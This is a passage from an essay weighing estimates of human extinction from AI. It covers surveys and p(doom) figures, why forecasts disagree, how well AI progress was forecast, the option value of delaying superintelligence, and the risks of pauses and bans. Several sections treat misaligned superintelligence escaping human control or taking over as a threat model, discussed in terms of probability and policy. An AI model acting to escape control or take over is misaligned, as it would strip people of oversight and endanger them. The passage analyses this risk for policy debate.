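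The estimates for AI are well above those for nuclear war in all three columns, but the ranking changes for smaller disasters. The tournament also asked how likely each hazard was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the superforecasters' median answers were 4 per cent for nuclear war and about 2 per cent for AI. Dividing their median extinction estimates by these figures suggests that they expected about one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. The calculation is rough and is based on opinions rather than evidence, but it shows that the superforecasters thought an AI disaster much harder to survive, even though they thought a nuclear one more likely.

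Estimates diverge for nuclear war as well as for AI. The experts' median for nuclear war, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is more than ten million times the analyst's estimate of 6 in a trillion a year.

### Newer estimates of the risk from AI

In the largest survey on the subject, in autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered questions about the future of AI. Different groups received different versions of the question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, adding the word "unimpeded". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates before a summit.

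| People asked | When | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | None given | 10% | 19.4% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Published in 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | 40–60% | 50.5% |
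| People attending the summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | AI kills everyone or nearly everyone | By 2100 | – | About 3% |

The researchers' means are much higher than their medians because a minority gave very high answers.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three researchers' recent estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent but did not give a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

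If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Williams's 70 per cent in three years is about 33 per cent a year, and Hubinger's 10 per cent in ten years is about 1 per cent a year. Williams's annual risk is therefore about 30 times as high as Hubinger's, although his overall figure is only seven times as high.

Other estimates have no clear time frame. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Axios lists 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton, 10 to 25 per cent for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99 per cent for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* represents LeCun's position with an illustrative scenario in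 which the risk is below 0.01 per cent.

Christiano declined to give a percentage. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### Why the numbers are disputed

People in the AI industry call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data to support it. Hinton said much the same about his own estimate, telling CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess."

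Nobody can use past cases to calculate the probability that a misaligned superintelligence will cause an irreversible global catastrophe. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural hazards could plausibly be, but there is no such record for superintelligence. This lack of data is not evidence that the risk is small, and governments have to decide what to do about AI with or without a numerical estimate. Stating a probability at least lets other people see how far they disagree.

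The meaning of an estimate can also change when people repeat it. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction by 2100, but he was estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe within a century. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 2023 survey's 14.4 per cent as an extinction risk, though the question also included disempowerment.

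Small changes in a question can change the answers too. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a higher median when the question mentioned humans' inability to control AI, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause the same outcome. The effect can be even larger among the public. In a separate survey for the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the extinction risk from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when respondents answered in odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. This suggests that many of them had no firm opinion about the probability.

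Who is surveyed matters at least as much as how the questions are worded. People who attend a talk on the dangers of AI are unlikely to represent the public, and people who build careers around existential risk usually think that the risk is large. The 2023 survey is less selective because it invited everyone who had published in certain venues, but only about 15 per cent of them replied. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look less reliable than it is.

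AI experts are not necessarily experts in AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to give lower estimates of the risk than those who see it as an agent that might escape control. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read them, so a one-time survey cannot show which came first.

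Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast to find the source of the disagreement. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast is a narrow sample, but this suggests that the gap between estimates of 0.01 and 99.99 per cent comes largely from opposite assumptions about speed and irreversibility, which averaging the two numbers would not resolve.

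### What success at forecasting AI progress shows

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, tested forecasters' judgement on the first of those questions by comparing 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

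Todd's own forecasts were among those that underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI systems would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. They reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a problem of that difficulty in September 2026.

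Even so, the boldest forecasts predicted progress a little faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two and a half years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent.

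The 2022 tournament produced a similar result. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

Underestimating AI progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent, but it doesn't show that the figure is far too low or that company leaders who give double-digit estimates deserve more trust. The size of the increase depends on the rest of the forecast. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it were built. The total risk would be 0.4 per cent. If the forecaster became certain that superintelligence was coming, the total would rise to 2 per cent, still below the experts' median. The chance that superintelligence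 would kill everyone depends on alignment, human resistance and the difficulty of killing everyone, and benchmark scores do little to test that estimate.

Forecasters can also predict AI's capabilities well and its effects badly, or the reverse. Most of those in Todd's comparison were wrong about capabilities but right that AI would not yet have changed employment or economic growth much. Extinction would be a far stranger effect than a change in employment or growth. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones.

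Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction. If it happened, no one would be left to check the forecasts, and survival is only weak evidence for low estimates over high ones. If someone thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and humanity survives the decade, they should still give the higher figure a 47 per cent chance of having been right.

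### The value of waiting to learn

Option value is the value of waiting to learn more before taking a step that cannot be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves it out. Engineers who leave a wild valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but if they flood it now and then learn that it was worth more wild, they cannot restore it. A planner who ignores this will build dams too readily, even if the planner does not mind taking risks.

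The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure has a probability of 5 per cent, and a failure costs 10. The expected value of proceeding now is

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.45$$

Waiting delays the benefits and perhaps loses some of them, so suppose that it multiplies the final result by 0.95. But it also gives researchers time to discover 60 per cent of the failures in advance. In those cases developers cancel the project and get 0. The chance of an undetected failure falls to 2 per cent, and the expected value of waiting is

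$$0.95 \times (0.95 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 10) \approx 0.71$$

Two changes to this example reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Proceed now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 10 and nobody can repair it | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| People can repair a failure, which cuts its cost to 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.893 |
| Failure costs 10, but waiting reveals nothing | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The case for waiting requires both an irreversible loss and useful evidence from the wait. If people can repair a failure, they can proceed and learn from it, as engineers did with aeroplanes. Waiting that reveals nothing only postpones the risk. A little evidence can be enough, since with a cost of 10, waiting is better if it reveals just 5 per cent of failures.

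The example also assumes that researchers never reject a safe system by mistake. If they sometimes did, waiting would still be better as long as they rejected fewer than about 29 per cent of safe systems. Whether a real delay would bring useful evidence depends on how openly weaker systems misbehave and how well developers investigate.

People who think the risk is lower than 5 per cent may still have reason to wait. Let p be the probability of failure and L its cost, and keep the other assumptions of the first example. Waiting is better than proceeding if

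$$L > \frac{0.05(1-p)}{0.62\,p}$$

| Probability of failure | Waiting is better if failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 0.38% | 21 |
| 0.01% | About 800 |

*The Economics of p(doom)* examines what risk of extinction a government acting in everyone's interest should accept in return for faster economic growth. Many people would make choices that imply failure is 21 times as bad as success is good. For example, someone who would give up superintelligence altogether rather than accept a risk above 4.5 per cent is weighing the outcomes this way. At the superforecasters' estimate, that person should prefer to wait. Someone who agreed with the lowest estimate in the table should wait only if they would refuse a risk of about one in 800.

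Waiting avoids the gamble only if other developers wait too, because a less careful rival could go ahead while one company paused. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Their aim was to make the option in the table's second column available before anyone had to choose it.

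### When delay does lasting harm

Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths, which would be as irreversible as those caused by a misaligned system. About 60 million people die each year, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them.

Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it was switched on. About 0.75 per cent of the people now alive would then die because of a one-year delay. If failure would kill everyone, a delay that reduced the chance of failure by more than 0.75 percentage points would, on average, save more of them than it lost. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point. If he is right, the delay would narrowly pass this very demanding test.

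His figure is speculative. He assumed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk, and that researchers, progressing at a steady pace, would need about 50 years to solve the alignment problem. Delay would look better if the estimate accounted for the time even a superintelligence would need to test and distribute treatments. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay much more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all future lives matter equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

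Other dangers would continue during a delay, and McAleese notes that an aligned superintelligence might remove them. Natural hazards add too little to matter, at about 0.0001 percentage points a year on Ord's figures. All the hazards in his table other than AI add up to about 9 per cent a century, or 0.09 percentage points a year. A delay would reduce the total risk if each year of alignment work reduced the danger from AI by more than 0.09 points. If alignment research stalled, the other risks would eventually outweigh the benefit of the delay.

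The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. McAleese warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during a pause and lets developers advance suddenly when it ends. In 2025 MacAskill leaned towards thinking that slightly faster AI progress at the time was good, because a shortage of computing power would then limit an intelligence explosion and society would notice the danger sooner. He still wanted people to be able to slow AI down later. His view is compatible with the option value of delay, because a year of delay is most valuable when researchers have systems that can teach them something important but cannot yet take over.

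### Bans that concentrate power

A government that could stop everyone else from building advanced AI would be very powerful. To enforce a ban, it might have to monitor computers and researchers, and it would be tempted to exempt its own laboratories. If an international authority did the same, it could become the inescapable kind of regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined. A ban could also become permanent out of habit. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of its potential.

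Supporters of a pause can reply that racing concentrates power too. The winner might control the most capable workforce and army in the world, and if its AI system were misaligned, no human would control them. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that leaving developers alone would keep power spread out, but a badly designed ban would still be unsafe.

A better answer is to apply the argument about irreversibility to the ban itself and make it reversible. Inspectors who count chips in large data centres need far less power than police who monitor every computer. Several countries could share control of the inspections, and the restrictions could lapse unless legislatures renewed them. Restrictions with expiry dates may still last a long time. Britain's income tax, for example, has officially been temporary since 1842, but Parliament renews it every year. Even so, a restriction that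 voters can repeal leaves more options open than either a permanent world authority or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If an existential catastrophe would destroy trillions of future lives, even a minute probability of one can outweigh every ordinary benefit. For example, if a project has a benefit of 1 and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a failure whose harm is a quadrillion on the same scale, the expected loss is 1,000. By this reasoning, anyone could stop any project by describing a terrible enough outcome and insisting that it was not quite impossible.

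Someone could use the same trick to argue against delay, by claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance that waiting a year will deprive humanity of a magnificent future in space. The result then depends on which side imagines the larger number.

Philosophers have not found a solution without serious drawbacks. One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and another is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed the problem with such proposals by imagining a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a prize but makes the prize vastly larger. Someone who accepts every trade ends up with almost no chance of winning anything, but stopping at any point means refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that the final trade must be better than the first if each is better than the one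 before.

Governments do not need to solve this puzzle before acting on AI risk, because most of the estimates are not tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the lower of the tournament's two medians for AI, comes to about one in 20,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of severe core damage at a reactor below one in 10,000 a year. No one is known to have died from the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, yet engineers and regulators spend heavily to prevent another.
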